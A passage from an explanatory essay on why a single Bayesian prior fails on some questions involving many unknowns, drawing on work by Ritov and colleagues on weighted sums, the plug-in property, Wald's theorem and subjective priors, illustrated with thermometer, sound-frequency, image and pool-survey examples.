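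| Prior with one unknown variance | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Average of xᵢ², minus 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The posterior correctly puts τ² near 0.25 but then applies it to every thermometer. A single test is too noisy to change this much.

Ritov and colleagues study sums of squares in which each term has its own weight. They can construct a prior for any particular set of weights by making the likely size of μᵢ depend on its weight. But then a thermometer's likely error would depend on how much the manager cared about it. They also prove that if a prior lets every squared value vary enough, then for nearly all truths, as measured by the prior, some set of weights makes the Bayesian estimate fail to reach the root-n rate.

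### The plug-in property

Questions about weighted sums of the unknowns themselves are simpler, but one prior cannot handle all of these either. For any posterior and any weights gᵢ,

E[Σ gᵢμᵢ | data] = Σ gᵢ E[μᵢ | data].

A Bayesian who reports posterior means has to estimate each μᵢ once and use the same estimates in every weighted sum, which is called the plug-in property. A frequentist can use one method for the separate values and another for the sum. Ritov proves that a posterior mean is always biased unless the data determine the quantity exactly. Small biases that do little harm in individual estimates can add up in a weighted sum.

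Suppose an engineer measures the strengths μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on of the frequencies in a sound. Each measurement Xᵢ has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n acts as a sample size. Statisticians call this the white-noise model. The engineer knows that μᵢ lies between −1/i and 1/i, so high frequencies are weak. Someone asks how closely the sound matches a reference sound, which means estimating Σgᵢμᵢ for weights gᵢ whose squares add up to 1. The direct estimate ΣgᵢXᵢ is unbiased and has a standard error of 1/√n whatever the weights are.

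If n is 10,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The 200th frequency has a strength of at most 0.005, so a measurement gives little information about it, and a Bayesian estimate stays close to the prior mean. Ritov and colleagues prove that if the prior is symmetric around 0, the bias is at least (1 − (a/σ)²) times the true value, where a is the largest possible strength and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bias is therefore at least 75% of the true value for the 200th frequency and 99% for the 1,000th. Shrinking the estimate is sensible for any one of these frequencies, because the bias it adds is smaller than the noise it removes.

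But the biases are all in the same direction if the true strengths are exactly 1/i above the 200th frequency and the reference sound has weights proportional to 1/i there and 0 elsewhere. Under independent symmetric priors, these biases then add up to at least 0.065, more than six times the direct estimate's standard error of 0.01. If n is 1,000,000 and the reference sound starts above the 2,000th frequency, the total bias is at least 0.020 and the standard error is 0.001.

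The theorem covers all priors that respect the limits, symmetric or not. For each of them, there is some truth and some weighted sum for which the Bayesian estimate does not achieve the root-n rate. With limits of 1/i, the estimate's error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4).

A flat prior for every μᵢ avoids this, because its posterior means are just the measurements. But it contradicts what the engineer knows, and the total squared error of those means is infinite over infinitely many frequencies. It also gives poor estimates of sums of squares, as it did for the thermometers. Even estimating the whole sound well is hard with a believable prior. In *Frasian Inference*, Wasserman discusses a similar model and calls the priors that achieve the best guaranteed rate "quite strange and unnatural".

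### A cleaner picture and a worse answer

Ritov and colleagues use the two Matlab pictures from their other experiment, the jet of fluid and the human spine, to demonstrate the problem. They added noise with a standard deviation of 13 to each of the jet's 110,100 pixels. Their Bayesian estimate used independent normal priors centred near the picture's average brightness, with the picture's true variance of about 316. It moved every noisy pixel about 35% of the way towards the average. They report that this reduced the mean squared error by 65%, but the variances they give imply that it fell to 65% of its original size, from 169 to about 110.

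They then estimated a weighted sum of the jet's pixels, using the brightness of the spine's pixels as weights. In 1,000 simulations, the direct estimate from the noisy picture had a root mean squared error of 1.04. Plugging in the cleaner picture gave an error of 19.01, nearly all of it bias. Cleaning the picture moves every pixel towards the average, which removes about 35% of what the chance correlation between the two pictures contributes to the sum. The direct estimate avoids this bias, and most of its noise cancels over so many pixels.

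This prior suits pictures poorly because it treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated. A prior that made large bright areas more probable would shrink the brightness estimates in those areas less, and should do better on this sum. The theorem suggests that such a prior would still fail on other sums, though those may be of no practical interest.

### Other averages in the pool survey

The prior with τ/π(x) in its exponent estimated the citywide share well but got the shares for the two halves of the city wrong. More interviews would not help, because the single number τ determines both.

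Giving each half of the city its own mean corrects these two estimates, until someone asks about families. Suppose half the residents in each area have children, and these are the true shares who would use the pool:

| | Near | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With children | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Without children | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.475 |

The prior with two means treats all the nearby kinds of resident as interchangeable, and does the same for the distant kinds. Staff have interviewed at most 500 of the million kinds, so the posterior mean is about 0.60 both for residents with children and for those without. Weighting the actual answers by 1/π(x) within each of these two groups would give estimates centred on 0.725 and 0.475, respectively.

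Let f be a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to every combination of features. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* challenges readers to write down one prior that lets a Bayesian learn the average outcome among people with f(X) = 1, for every possible f. With a random sample, a frequentist can average the outcomes of the sampled people who satisfy the rule. The author had found a prior for the overall average but did not know how to write one that worked for even 100 rules at once.

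The statistician can handle a short list of rules with a logistic regression that has one term for each rule and lets individual kinds of resident vary around its predictions. Fitting the regression by maximum likelihood makes the predicted number of yeses among the sampled people who satisfy each rule match the actual number. With a large random sample and broad priors on the coefficients, the Bayesian estimates for all the listed groups will be close to right. But the list must have far fewer rules than there are interviews, and twenty yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules.

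The draft does not mention that the frequentist method is reliable for any rule chosen before seeing the data, but not for all rules at once. After the survey, an analyst could choose the rule that picks out exactly the kinds of resident who said yes, and the method would estimate that 100% of them want the pool. The posterior does not have this weakness, because what it implies about a rule does not depend on when the rule was chosen. But a Bayesian who wants a guarantee has to choose the question before writing down the prior.

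The author grants that some rules may be so ridiculous that no evidence, even data on a million patients, should convince us that the average is 0.9. This concedes too much. If someone fixed the rule in advance and randomly sampled a million patients who satisfied it, the standard error of their average would be about 0.0003, however ridiculous the rule. The author argues more convincingly that science may eventually give people reason to ask about more rules than any prior could accommodate, including rules that nobody can yet imagine.

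### Wald's theorem

Bayesians can cite Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which seems to guarantee a suitable prior. The risk of a procedure is its expected loss under a given truth. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure has risk at least as low under every truth and lower under some. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, every admissible procedure is Bayesian for some prior or is a limit of such procedures.

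When there are only two possible truths, we can draw the argument on a graph. Each procedure is a point whose coordinates are its risks under the two truths. Choosing between two procedures at random gives any point on the line between them, so the set of available points has no dents or holes. An admissible procedure lies on the lower left edge of this set, and we can draw a straight line that touches the set there without cutting through it. The line's slope gives a non-negative weight for each truth. These weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are a prior under which the procedure has the lowest possible average risk.

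The city's pilot survey shows that a rule can be best under a prior that its user does not hold. Suppose the only possible shares are 60% and 30%, and the city declares the share to be 60% if at least five of ten residents say yes. If both mistakes are equally bad, this rule is best for anyone whose prior probability that the share is 60% lies between about 0.34 and 0.64. If wrongly declaring 60% is ten times as bad as the opposite mistake, the same rule is best for a prior probability between about 0.84 and 0.95. Someone who picked five because it is half of ten held neither prior. Ritov concludes only that a person whose software can run nothing but Bayesian procedures could still use it for most statistical problems.

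Ritov and colleagues use Wald's theorem to show that a Bayesian who is free to choose the prior can bring the worst-case risk arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The result requires that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the truth, and that a finite set of distributions can approximate the model closely. To handle two losses, they divide each by its best achievable size, add them and apply the theorem to the total. A single prior then gives a procedure with the best worst-case rate for both. The engineer could use such a prior to estimate both the whole sound and its match with one reference sound.

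This is compatible with the theorem about weighted sums, because a suitable prior exists if the engineer states the questions first, whereas any prior the engineer chooses before the questions are stated fails on some question. The theorem's argument also works for a longer list of questions, but it limits only the total loss. If the best possible loss on each of 100 questions is one unit, the total could be as high as 100 units, and one question could account for nearly all of it.

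Ritov and colleagues caution that the prior may depend on things that should not affect a belief, such as the loss function, the sampling probabilities or the reference sound. They also caution that the result is one estimate that balances the two losses. They do not prove that using the same prior to find the best estimate for each loss separately would give the best rate for both.

### Whether anyone can hold an honest prior

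Ritov distinguishes three kinds of Bayesian. Subjective Bayesians use priors that state their beliefs, formal Bayesians choose priors pragmatically, and model-based Bayesians use priors that describe a real process, such as how a factory makes the machines it later tests.

Ritov puts Thomas Bayes in the last group. Bayes imagined someone throwing a ball onto a table and then throwing n more in the same way, counting how many land to the right of the first. The first ball is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so every count from 0 to n has the same probability. The uniform prior follows from how the experimenter throws the balls, and even a frequentist can accept it.

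Ritov's main claim is that nobody can be a subjective Bayesian about a very large number of unknowns. Each of the paper's examples has a good estimator, and a suitable prior can usually reproduce it, but those priors are designed with the estimator in mind. Ritov accepts that an honest Bayesian could suspect a weak link between θ and π in the survey example, but not the unrestricted link that the repair requires. This view is plausible for the survey of firstborn students, but less so for the heart attack study.

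Ritov also argues from sample size. Suppose a researcher tries to predict a disease from 100,000 genetic markers. Good methods use more markers when there are more patients. A common kind of prior assumes that a few markers matter and the rest have no effect. To imitate these methods with that kind of prior, the researcher would have to expect more markers to matter because the study had grown, which is no reason to change a belief about biology. But this objection applies to a particular family of priors. If the researcher believes that a few markers have large effects and many have gradually smaller ones, a larger study will detect more of them without any change in the prior. Ritov describes a prior of this kind in passing.

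Ritov argues that Savage's theorem does not justify the subjective Bayesian position either. It shows that a person with consistent preferences weights the states by some set of probabilities, but not that the person believes those probabilities. Savage's own small worlds support this, since Jones chose correctly among car tickets as if the probability of a move were 2/3, although he believed it was 1/2. Ritov also argues that Savage's axioms do not require someone who has seen one set of data to act consistently with what they would have done after seeing another. This is true of a person who starts applying the axioms only after seeing the data. If the person ranks complete plans in advance, the data are part of the state, and the same probabilities apply to the plan for every possible result.

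### How rare the failures are

A defender of the prior can reply that it may still be the right one to hold even if it fails on some questions, because those questions are rare. So8res made a similar reply about π, and the theorem that guarantees success with prior probability one seems to support this argument.

The believer is right in one sense. If we choose a rule by tossing a coin for each of the million kinds of resident, the average of θ(x) among the chosen kinds will typically differ from ψ by less than 0.0005, whatever the values of θ(x). A statistician who has estimated ψ well and gives that estimate for every rule will therefore be right about almost all of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules.

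But people don't choose their questions at random. The city asks about families because it suspects that they are keener on swimming, and a doctor asks about smokers because they may respond differently to a drug. Ritov and colleagues note that their theorem offers no guarantee if the question and the truth are chosen together. They also show that in the white-noise model, if the strengths are independent and uniform within their limits, nearly every truth has some weighted sum that a given prior gets wrong, even though such failures are rare among questions.

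They accept that a model-based Bayesian may not need to worry about the small biases. If a real process produced the unknowns independently, the biases will cancel in most sums. Someone who assumed independence for lack of a better idea has no assurance that they will.

Someone who believes the prior could also check its answer to each new question against the data. In a survey that draws 10,000 residents, the weighted answers from residents with children would differ from the predicted 0.60 by about eight standard errors. If the prior had given some probability to a difference between residents with children and other residents, updating by Bayes' theorem would move the prediction toward the survey result.

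But it could not do this for every rule. If the statistician divided the prior probability equally among all the rules that might matter, each would get about 10^(−315,653). The 500 answers in the original survey can raise the odds of any rule, relative to no rule at all, by a factor of less than 10^100, which is too little to make up for such a small starting probability. The prior must therefore favour a tiny fraction of the rules from the start, such as those about distance, age or children, and the statistician has to guess which groups people will have reason to ask about.
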